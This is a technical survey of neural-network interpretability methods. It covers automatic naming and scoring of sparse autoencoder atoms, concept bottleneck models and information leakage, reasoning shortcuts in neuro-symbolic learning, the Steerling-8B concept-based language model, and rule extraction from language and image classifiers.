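People cannot name thousands or millions of atoms by hand, so language models do most of the naming. Paulo and colleagues ran their models on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each atom was active. For each atom, they showed a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short description. One atom was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its description was about words for movement or change, often a return. The team estimated the cost at $200 per million atoms.

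The choice of passages affects an atom's name. Passages with the strongest activations tend to produce a short, specific description that doesn't fit passages where the atom is less active, while passages from the whole range of strengths can produce a description too vague to be useful. Some atoms have almost no passages to name them from. In the dictionary of 131,000 atoms, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens.

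A second language model then scores the description by using it to predict activations in other passages. In *simulation*, the model predicts the atom's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In *detection*, it decides whether the atom is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones where the atom is active. Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no tests because an atom is inactive in nearly all text, so predicting whether it is active matters more than predicting how strongly. A description tested this way is close to a logical atom, since it is true or false of each passage.

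### What the scores reward and miss

Descriptions can score well on these tests by covering most of an atom's activations, even if they also cover much else. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of an atom that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every passage shown to the language model contains "Hello Tom", the description will probably mention only "Tom". Random passages rarely contain "Tom", so they rarely expose the mistake. The paper also reports an informal check of descriptions rewritten as text-matching rules. About half the rules matched their atom almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

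One remedy is to test descriptions on passages that are easily mistaken for activating ones. EleutherAI, a research group that develops tools for naming atoms, uses passages that activate other atoms with similar directions. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the atom. They also split each description into components, so that one atom can have several meanings, and revise it step by step. They report better descriptions, and their stricter test revealed biases in existing methods.

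A description can score perfectly and still have this kind of error. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) examined an atom described as the verb "search" and its variants. The description had perfect detection and fuzzing scores, but the atom was inactive on several uses of these words in the same passages. Other descriptions are simply wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses an atom that Neuronpedia, a public database of atoms, described as web development instructions. Text written to fit that description did not activate the atom, which responded to code in the programming language Dart. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a manual check of 50 Gemma 2 atoms found that 38% of the descriptions failed in some way.

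An accurate description may also fit many atoms. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 atoms that experts had labelled by hand. Of these, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other atom, though this figure may not be typical because many of the labels concern singular and plural forms. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 atoms, so "the model uses its plural-noun atom" could refer to any of them. Detection cannot reveal shared labels because it tests each atom separately. McCann proposes testing whether a description can be used to distinguish passages that activate one atom from passages that activate a similar one.

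A scorer can do well on these tests without using the descriptions. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for GPT-2 mark an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the atom is inactive and 1.9 where it is active. A rule that counts marks and ignores the description was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The rule needs to know how many marks the inactive passages have, but a similar rule without this information still reached 90.5%. The descriptions do contain information, because on passages without such cues, predicted and true strengths had a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A high fuzzing score alone is still weak evidence for a description, though Chen did not find that published rankings of atoms were wrong.

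Scores are an equally weak basis for comparing types of SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the text collection, the sample of passages, the wording of the descriptions and the model that writes them together affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on one small model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines are competitive with trained SAEs on standard measures. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) try to assess atoms without written descriptions, to separate the quality of the atom from that of its description.

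A description based on activating text also leaves out an atom's effect on the model. The encoder weights determine when an atom is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the representation. Paulo and colleagues found an atom that makes the model produce words about reputation, though the text that activates it has no simple pattern. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare decoder directions with the model's output weights to see which tokens each atom promotes. About a quarter of the atoms in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group, such as "trusted", "Trust" and "distrust", though the exact share depends on the thresholds used. The remaining atoms may still matter to the model, for instance by directing its attention to earlier words, but a list of promoted tokens does not explain them. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents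 an agent that writes separate hypotheses about what activates an atom, what it does to the output and how the two are connected, then revises them after further tests.

### From strength to yes or no

The threshold that turns a named direction into a logical atom can make the atom easier to interpret. Quirke and colleagues describe an atom whose top 70% of activations occur inside the documentation of Python code. The lowest 30% also occur in many unrelated contexts. A threshold between the two ranges gives a fairly clean logical atom, "this is Python documentation", but leaves the lowest 30% of activations unexplained.

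Ignoring differences of degree also makes exact reconstruction impossible. In the two-coordinate example, a photograph with a little water and a lot of sand has a different representation from one with a lot of water and a little sand. If the description records only that water and sand are present, it is the same for both photographs, so no decoder can reconstruct both representations from it.

Quirke and colleagues trained dictionaries in which every strength is 0 or 1 and compared them with dictionaries that use graded strengths. Most were for transcoders, a variant of the SAE that predicts a block's output from its input. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the mean F1 score for detection rose from 0.67 with graded strengths to 0.84 with binary ones. However, the binary dictionaries rebuilt the model's values less accurately and increased its prediction error more when substituted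 for the original block. In a smaller model, they also contained atoms with no readable meaning that were active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no atom with graded strengths was active on more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues gave more weight to frequently active atoms, the binary dictionaries lost their advantage in this smaller model.

They suspect that the information once carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent atoms. They argue that if this always happens, no method can fully decompose a network into readable parts, and the mind may not be built from logical atoms, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus maintained. The evidence is not yet strong enough for that conclusion. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different training objective, which discourages atoms from being active on many inputs.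 Its atoms remained sparse, and it found no significant increase in rebuilding error over its baselines.

### Atoms as probabilities

SAEs leave open what an atom's strength measures. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose an answer based on how language models learn. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate both the text so far and the next token. A model that predicts the next token well must then have information about which concepts produced the text. Under three conditions, they prove that its representation f(x) of a text x is approximately

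f(x) ≈ b + Σ A_c log p(c | x)

On this account, a representation is a weighted sum of directions, with one direction A_c for each possible value c of each concept, such as "past tense". The weight of A_c is log p(c | x), the logarithm of the probability of c given the text x.

Because these values are logarithms of probabilities, a value near zero means that the concept is almost certainly present, whereas in an SAE it means that the atom is absent. For example, if a text is 99% likely to be in the past tense and 1% likely to be in the present, the logarithms are about −0.01 and −4.6. Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) still uses an encoder and a decoder, but it drops the ReLU, which would erase the negative values. It also applies the sparsity penalty after converting the values back towards probabilities, so that few concepts are likely at once.

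The proof requires that the model's output tokens are varied enough, that the text almost completely determines the concepts, and that the likely concepts differ only slightly from one next token to another. The second requirement is strong because much ordinary text is ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues tested ConCA on 27 pairs of texts that each differ in one concept. They trained a classifier to recognise the difference and compared its output with the closest ConCA or SAE atom. The correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of ConCA and 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. The theory behind ConCA also justifies using the classifier as the reference, so this comparison is partly circular. A more independent test used 113 classification tasks with few training examples. ConCA often did better than SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its lead was more consistent on eight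 tasks with altered or unfamiliar inputs.

If the theory is right, a logical atom has a natural threshold, with a concept counting as present when its probability exceeds one half. The experiments do not yet establish that anyone can apply this threshold, because they rely on correlation, which ignores scale and offset. A ConCA value can correlate closely with a probability even if it is not itself a probability.

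### One concept per representation

Clustering sorts representations into groups and treats each group as a concept, without using thresholds. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, can produce coherent concepts but has to compare every pair of representations. K-means, which assigns each representation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, is much faster, but its groups may be less coherent.

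Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, combine clustering with an autoencoder. Their method maps each token's representation to a point and replaces that point with the nearest vector in a learned codebook. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original representation from that vector alone. With 500,000 tokens, the method took about nine minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory. K-means took seven minutes and 17.5 gigabytes, while hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for only 200,000 tokens. To test whether the concepts mattered, they removed a concept's direction from the representation and measured the change in the model's confidence. For a Llama model judging toxic comments, the change was 0.123 with their method, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with K-means. For RoBERTa, an older model, their method produced a slightly smaller change than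 the other two.

A code either applies to a representation or does not, so it has a truth value without any threshold. But each representation has only one code. If one code means "water" and another means "sand", then "water AND sand" is never true, and the codebook needs a separate code for a beach.

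## Can named concepts be trained into a network, and do they keep their meaning?

Dictionary atoms get their names only after training, whereas in a concept bottleneck model the researcher chooses the named concepts first and trains the network to answer from them alone. If this works as intended, nobody has to guess afterwards what the units mean. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described this design in 2020 and tried it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds.

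### Training and correcting a concept bottleneck

The network has two parts. The first turns the input into one value per concept, usually between 0 and 1. The second, often just a weighted sum, turns those values into an answer. Each training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the correct answer. Training uses a concept loss, which penalises concept values that differ from the labels, and an answer loss, which penalises wrong answers.

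There are three ways to combine them. In *independent* training, the second part learns from the true concept labels and never sees the first part's predictions. In *sequential* training, the first part learns the concepts and is then frozen, and the second part learns from its predictions, so it can allow for typical mistakes. In *joint* training, both parts learn together from a single sum:

total loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss

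Here the answer loss also changes the first part, and the weight λ determines how much the concept labels still matter.

A bottleneck lets a person correct a mistake without retraining. In the earlier scoring rule for beaches, water counts 2 points, sand 3 and an indoor wall −4, and the total must exceed 4. If the sand in a photograph is so pale that the network gives it only 0.2, with water at 0.9 and wall at 0, the total is 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 and the network rejects "beach". Someone who sees the sand can set its value to 1, which raises the total to 4.8 and changes the answer. Independent training suits such corrections because the second part of the network has learned from exact zeros and ones.

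The design requires someone to label every concept in the training data, and its second part cannot use anything missing from the list of concepts.

### Concept embeddings

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, address the second cost by giving each concept a whole vector instead of one number. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, sets out the operations. For a yes-or-no concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent". It uses them to predict the probability p that the concept is present, and then weights the vectors by that prediction:

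p × (vector for "present") + (1 − p) × (vector for "absent")

The network computes both vectors separately for each input. Two photographs can both have p = 1 for sand and still give the final layer different vectors, which may encode the colour of the sand, the footprints in it or the boats behind it. The final layer can use this extra information, so the model recovers accuracy that it would lose with only a short list of concepts.

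The same freedom makes the model harder to interpret. A person can still switch "sand" on or off, but the name now stands for a vector whose contents are not listed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that concept embeddings may be even less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks, because their richer representations tend to amplify leakage.

### How concept values leak information

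*Leakage* means that a concept's value carries information beyond the concept's stated meaning. It can happen even when each concept is represented by a single number. Suppose a network has to distinguish beaches from lake shores using only the concepts water and sand. Both are present in every photograph, so their true values don't help. But a jointly trained network can learn to output 0.90 for water at a beach and 0.99 at a lake. Both values count as "water is present", so the concept predictions look perfect, while the final layer classifies every photograph correctly by testing whether the water value exceeds 0.95.

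The explanation is now misleading, since "water and sand" is the stated reason for two different answers. Corrections can also make a right answer wrong. If a person looks at a beach, agrees that there is water and rounds 0.90 up to 1, the answer changes from "beach" to "lake shore".

*There Was Never a Bottleneck* cites two 2021 reports of leakage, one by Margeloiu and colleagues and one by Mahinpei and colleagues. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an earlier test that restricts the bottleneck to concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer. The true values of these concepts would not help, so any accuracy above guessing must come from leakage. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answers "male" by encoding a basketball team's name in the concept "young". Leakage of this kind does not lower accuracy, so it does not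 show up in ordinary performance figures.

The paper extends the test to the whole bottleneck. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then adds them one at a time, weakest first, and compares how well the learned and true values predict the answer at each step. The score averages the amounts by which the learned values do better. It is 0 if they never do better and close to 1 if they leak a lot.

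Other measures use information theory. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks about the task when

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If beaches and lake shores are equally common, the true value of "water" reveals 0 bits about the answer, and the predicted value reveals 1 bit, which is enough to settle it. Concepts can also leak about each other, for example if the value for "sand" indicates how much water there is.

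*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both kinds of measure to four architectures, each trained on discovered concepts with one random seed.

| Architecture | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embeddings leaked almost twice as much as the ordinary bottleneck on both measures, which is consistent with the criticism of them, although one seed is weak evidence. The energy-based model appears to leak least, but *Measuring What Matters* explains that it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information about the answer. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the concepts also determine the answer.

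Measurements of leakage are uncertain because mutual information has to be estimated from samples. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its measure mainly on synthetic data. The number of features and concepts strongly affected leakage, and the classifier used for the estimate affected how stable the results were.

### What it costs to stop the leak

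The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final layer. With such *hard* concepts, 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1. In the example, this removes the leak and cuts accuracy from 100% to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy falls because the list of concepts is incomplete, which the leak had hidden. A network with hard concepts can still pass extra information by assigning a concept the wrong value, but checking the concepts against their labels reveals these errors.

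*There Was Never a Bottleneck* takes a different approach by changing the training objective. It draws on a distinction between *sufficient* representations, which retain all the information about a variable, and *minimal* ones, which contain nothing else. An ordinary concept loss pushes only towards sufficiency. Values of 0.90 and 0.99 both identify water, for example, so the difference between them can carry other information. Pushing towards minimality requires an additional penalty. That penalty cannot supply missing concepts, so the model still loses whatever accuracy depended on them.

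A *side channel* preserves accuracy by passing other information from the input to the final layer alongside the concepts, so training is less likely to push extra information into the concepts. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage* counts the side channel as a route for leakage, because nothing restricts what it carries. The paper also notes that models with a side channel can become much less accurate when the final layer has to use the concepts alone.

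### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Hard concepts and a closed side channel still don't guarantee that each concept matches its name. Concept labels are expensive, and some *neuro-symbolic* systems do without them. These systems use a network to predict concepts, then compute the answer from those concepts with logical rules that researchers supply. The network is trained only on inputs and correct answers, so it has to learn concepts that lead the rules to those answers.

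Suppose each input shows two cards with a handwritten 0 or 1 on each. Call the digits a and b. The rule is a XOR b, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network might learn to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True a, b | Learned a, b | True a XOR b | Learned a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

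A network can answer every training example correctly and obey the rule it was given, yet misidentify the concepts in its input. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines as a distribution over concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Better training or more examples can remove concept errors that worsen the fit, but they cannot remove a shortcut, because it already fits as well as possible.

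The mistake becomes visible when someone reuses the concepts in a new rule. Under the rule a AND b, the network answers 1 for two zeros and 0 for two ones. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) formally link shortcuts to the optima of the loss function and note that shortcuts lead to poor performance on unfamiliar data.

The problem affects more than one way of adding logic to a network. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that shortcuts can arise whenever the rules allow the correct answer to follow from wrong concepts. A loss that scores only the answer then does not penalize the wrong concepts. Some systems soften the rules to return values between true and false, but this usually preserves the same solutions, including the unintended ones.

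### What rules shortcuts out

The number of shortcuts depends partly on the architecture. If the network reads both cards together, it can assign any digits to a pair as long as their XOR is correct. Each of the four true pairs then has two acceptable readings, which gives 2⁴ = 16 solutions, and only one is right. If the network must also redraw the cards from its concepts, it has to give different pairs different readings, which leaves 4 solutions. If it reads each card separately, only 2 remain, one with both digits right and one with both inverted.

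Whether concepts keep their meaning also depends on the rule and the data. With separate readings and the rule a AND b, only the correct solution fits all four pairs. Two ones give 1 only if the network reads both as 1, and a one beside a zero then gives 0 only if the network reads the zero as 0. But if the training data contains no pairs of a one and a zero, three solutions fit.

Adding rules can also help concepts keep their meaning. Suppose a network assigns the values 0 to 3 to four kinds of handwritten digit, using each value once, and is trained only on the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight assignments satisfy both sums. Adding 0 + 1 = 1 leaves two, the correct one and one that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 as well leaves only the correct one.

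*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) automates this kind of search. It treats shortcuts as symmetries, ways of rearranging the concepts that leave every constraint satisfied. One algorithm lists all the shortcuts, and another adds constraints until none remain. The paper also shows by counterexample that even when the constraints discriminate between concepts, a shortcut can survive in a longer cycle, where several concepts each take the place of the next.

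Concept labels remove shortcuts directly, and sometimes a few are enough. If the network reads the two cards separately, one labelled card is enough to choose between the two remaining solutions to the XOR task. Once the network reads the first card correctly, it must also read the second correctly to match the answers.

Labels for one concept don't always determine what a network learns for another. Suppose a car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is in the road, and the training data has labels only for the light. When the light is green, the network has to detect pedestrians correctly to give the correct answer. When the light is red, the car must stop either way, so the network can be wrong about pedestrians and still give the correct answer. It could then fail badly in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) concludes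 that in many tasks the network does not have enough information to learn the correct concepts. To be sure of a concept's meaning, a researcher therefore has to check the concept itself, including on inputs where the answer does not depend on it.

### Named concepts in a language model

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and no complete list of them exists. In 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with built-in concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can do so in any order within a block of 64.

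The team first had another language model tag millions of passages. Software grouped the nearly 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts, and a smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with them. Annotators who saw only the words most typical of each concept found it recognisable in 55% of their responses and incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by people scored 3.50. The labels on individual passages were weaker. A language model rated their relevance to new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average, so the labels that Steerling treats as true are often only loosely right.

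A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. Steerling predicts the probability that the concept occurs at each token and combines these into the probability that it occurs at least once. If the token probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928, so one token with a high probability is enough to satisfy the label.

The concept module sits between the last ordinary layer and the layer that scores possible tokens. It writes the representation as a sum:

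representation = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each known concept has a direction, which the module multiplies by the concept's predicted probability. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels. Training pushes them to reproduce whatever the known concepts leave out, and another loss discourages the two groups from overlapping. The residual is what neither group captures. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a time.

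Because the scoring layer is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the residual. For example, if the known concepts add 1.5 to the score for "waves", the unknown concepts add 4.0 and the residual adds 0.5, the total is 6.0.

Despite its origins, the module is not a bottleneck in the 2020 sense, because it blocks no information when the model is in use. The residual is defined as the difference between the representation and the two concept parts, so the three always add up to the original representation. In Barbiero's code for Steerling, one line subtracts the concept part and the next adds it back. Any pressure to rely on concepts comes from training, during which the team randomly dropped 10% of the residual at first and 30% later. Before the release, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*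 (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version that had no residual.

### How much of each prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a prediction that passes through the concept module as

(|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to a token's score. The average share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a second stage with more mathematics and code, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. The residual accounts for the remaining 10.7% in the final model.

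These figures are a poor measure of how much of a prediction has a human-readable name, because they count known and unknown concepts together. In the "waves" example, the share is 5.5/6, or 92%, but the known concepts supply only a quarter of the score. An experiment on a smaller model suggests that the unknown concepts matter considerably. Storing their directions in a compressed form, without changing the known concepts, lowered the share from about 90% to about 80%.

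The measure also ignores whether contributions cancel. If the known concepts add 5 points, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the two sets of concepts together have a share of 90%, even though the residual's 1 point is half of the total of 2.

Removing the residual would force the share to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tested how this affects performance by training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. Without it, the model's prediction error was clearly higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so closing this side channel removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance, though they tested only a small model.

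The finished model seems to depend less on its residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's announcement, reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several tasks. The two results are compatible because a model can use the residual while learning, and the random dropping trains it to work when part of the residual is missing. Removing the residual also leaves the unknown concepts in place, so the second result does not show that the named concepts are sufficient.

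### Do Steerling's concepts keep their names?

Madsen and colleagues recognise that leakage can remain even when a model's contributions add up exactly. In their example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. The model correctly calculates how much the concept contributes to a token, but the concept's name only partly explains that contribution.

To limit this, they often replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones during training, as in independent training of a bottleneck. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its name. In the smaller model, the rating was about 3.7 when they used the true labels half of the time and about 2.6 when they phased the labels out entirely. The model's general abilities, as measured by benchmarks, were the same either way. Using the labels therefore had little downside, and without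 them many names would have become unreliable.

The full model phased out the labels only in its second stage of training and ended with a rating of 3.81. The measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in that stage, then rose to 2.863 during instruction training. The rating and the concepts' share of predictions both improved during instruction training, so neither reflects the increase in overlap.

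A more direct check is to add a concept's direction to the representation and see whether the text changes to match. After the main training run, this worked only in part. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for text quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. For roughly a third of the concepts, the module did not register the concept as active at any steering strength. Having a named direction therefore did not ensure that the model would respond to it as the name suggests. The team then added short training phases that rewarded the right response, and the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

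### The cost in performance

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. The model averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, compares it with six open models of similar size, all trained with more computation. Steerling beats two older ones, LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), which used about twice as much. But LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, also used about twice as much and scores 61.8%, and OLMo 2 7B, which used four times as much, scores 67.3%. The models also differ in their training data, so these gaps do not show how much the concepts themselves lower the score.

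For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained families of smaller models with and without the module on the same data. The models with the module performed slightly worse, and the gap stayed the same as the models grew. The largest of these runs used less than a two-hundredth of Steerling's computation, so applying the finding to models of Steerling's size is an extrapolation. However, the fit to the smaller models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72.

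The exact accounting covers only the last step of the computation. Steerling's 32 ordinary layers, which have no named parts, determine which concepts are active. Guide Labs itself says Steerling is "not a fully transparent model".

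## How are a network's decisions written as rules?

A concept bottleneck usually turns its concepts into an answer with a weighted sum, which the reader has to recalculate for every input. A rule such as "if water AND sand AND NOT wall, then beach" is easier to apply. Researchers were already extracting such rules from neural networks in the 1990s. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides the early methods into two families. *Pedagogical* methods treated the network as a black box and trained a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate its answers. *Decompositional* methods worked through the weights, wrote rules for one layer and substituted them into the rules for the next. According to *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), researchers developed these methods for small datasets such as Iris, a table of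 flower measurements, and the methods became impractical as networks grew deeper.

### From one unit to a whole network

A single unit shows the basic idea. Suppose it has three yes-or-no inputs, a, b and c, with weights 2, 2 and −3 and a bias (a constant added to the total) of −3. It fires when

2a + 2b − 3c − 3 > 0

If a and b are true and c is false, the total is 1 and the unit fires. If a or b is false, the total is at most −1, and if c is true, the total is at most −2. The unit therefore fires exactly when "a AND b AND NOT c" is true. This rule follows from the weights, so it holds for all eight combinations of inputs.

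For a larger network, one could run every combination of atoms through it and use OR to join the combinations that produce "beach". But k atoms have 2ᵏ combinations, so twenty atoms need a table of about a million rows. The 312 attributes in CUB, a collection of labelled bird photographs, would need about 8 × 10⁹³ rows.

Simplifying the formula afterwards doesn't always help. For example, a unit that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are true is easy to describe in words or as a weighted sum. Written as *clauses* (groups of atoms joined by AND) joined by OR, it needs one clause for every set of ten inputs, 184,756 in total.

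Current methods avoid the full table in one of two ways. Some start from a trained network and record only the combinations that occur in real data. Others train a network with a layer that already works like a rule.

### Extracting rules from a language model

NEUROLOGIC starts by turning the neurons of one layer into yes-or-no statements, which Geng and colleagues call *hidden predicates*. These are logical atoms that don't have names yet. For each neuron and each class, the program looks for the threshold t with the highest purity:

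purity = (share of the class's inputs with activation ≥ t) + (share of other inputs with activation < t)

If a neuron reaches the threshold on 90% of sad tweets and stays below it on 80% of the others, its purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A perfect neuron scores 2, and one unrelated to the class scores about 1. The program keeps the neurons with the highest purity for each class.

Every input now gives a row of true and false values. The program collects the different rows that occur within a class and joins them with OR. In one of the paper's examples, five inputs produce three different rows over four predicates:

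(p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃ AND p₄) OR (p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃ AND NOT p₄) OR (p₁ AND p₂ AND NOT p₃ AND p₄)

This is equivalent to "p₁ AND p₂ AND (p₃ OR p₄)". NEUROLOGIC shortens its rules with a decision tree. The tree can also drop predicates that make little difference, so the short rule may not be exactly equivalent to the long one.

The last step is grounding. For tables of numbers, the program trains another decision tree that uses the input features to predict when a predicate is true. For text, it masks one word at a time and checks whether the predicate switches from true to false. If so, it records the word and its position, such as "sad" near the end of a sentence.

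Geng and colleagues compared NEUROLOGIC with CGXPLAIN and ECLAIRE, two methods that extract rules layer by layer, on small networks trained on four tabular datasets. The table lists each method's rule fidelity (the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree) and average number of clauses.

| Task | NEUROLOGIC | CGXPLAIN | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features | 90.3%, 10.8 clauses | 92.4%, 3.6 clauses | 91.4%, 87.0 clauses |
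| Breast cancer: receptor status | 92.7%, 5.8 clauses | 94.7%, 5.9 clauses | 94.7%, 48.3 clauses |
| Breast cancer: tumour type | 92.0%, 3.6 clauses | 89.1%, 5.2 clauses | 89.4%, 30.0 clauses |
| Particle signals from a telescope | 90.8%, 6.0 clauses | 91.5%, 7.4 clauses | 87.4%, 392.2 clauses |

NEUROLOGIC was the fastest of the three on every task, taking 17 seconds on the telescope data compared with 240 for ECLAIRE, but its fidelity was not consistently better. The paper also reports that its clauses are far shorter, but this comparison looks unreliable. The paper lists an average length of 1,513 for ECLAIRE's clauses on the telescope data, which have only ten features. A clause needs at most an upper and a lower limit for each feature, or 20 conditions in all, so 1,513 is probably the total for all 392 clauses. The average would then be about 3.9, close to NEUROLOGIC's 3.6.

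The larger test used a version of DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and 66 million parameters, that was trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The rules for its last layer have 114 clauses, averaging four to six predicates each. They classified 80.58% of the tweets correctly, and the model classified 80.59% correctly. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, which is how often the rules give the same answer as the model. With these accuracies, the rules and the model must agree on at least 61% of tweets, but they could disagree on all the rest.

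Rules for earlier layers were longer and less accurate. The first layer's rules had 240 clauses and were right on 39% of tweets. The words that grounded the main sadness rule were mostly common ones such as "the", "i" and "of" in the first two layers, but words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression" in the last layer.

The evidence for individual words varies a lot. For one sadness neuron in the last layer, masking "sad" switched the predicate off in 25 of 31 cases. The five purest neurons in that layer all favour joy, and masking each word listed for them, such as "laughter" or "hilarious", switched the neuron's predicate off only one to three times.

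### Extracting rules from image classifiers

Geng and colleagues designed VisionLogic for image classifiers. It uses the last layer before the output, where each neuron adds its weight times its activation to a class's score. For each neuron, the program finds the class to which it contributes most, compared with other neurons. It then takes the correctly classified images of that class in which this neuron makes the largest contribution, and uses the neuron's lowest activation among them as the threshold. If three such images have activations of 2.1, 3.0 and 4.6, the threshold is 2.1.

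The explanation for a single image is the AND of all its true predicates. For a whole class, the program could join the rows from the training images with OR, but this rule can be too specific to fit new images. Geng and colleagues therefore replace the Boolean rule with a comparison of average ranks, though the atoms are still true or false. They rank each class's predicates by how often each is true in that class's training images. For a new image, the program averages the ranks of the true predicates in each class's list and picks the class with the lowest average. Suppose an image has two true predicates, which rank 1 and 3 for "fox" and 2 and 40 for "church". The averages are 2 and 21, so the program picks "fox".

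Geng and colleagues tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNet-Base) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-T). They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Network | Agreement with network | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of network | Predicates per image | Predicates per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.2% | 57.8% | 80.9% | 9.5 | 567 |
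| ConvNet-Base | 72.1% | 67.3% | 83.8% | 33.8 | 825 |
| ViT-B | 70.5% | 65.0% | 81.1% | 42.6 | 1,077 |
| Swin-T | 69.7% | 64.6% | 81.5% | 53.6 | 1,227 |

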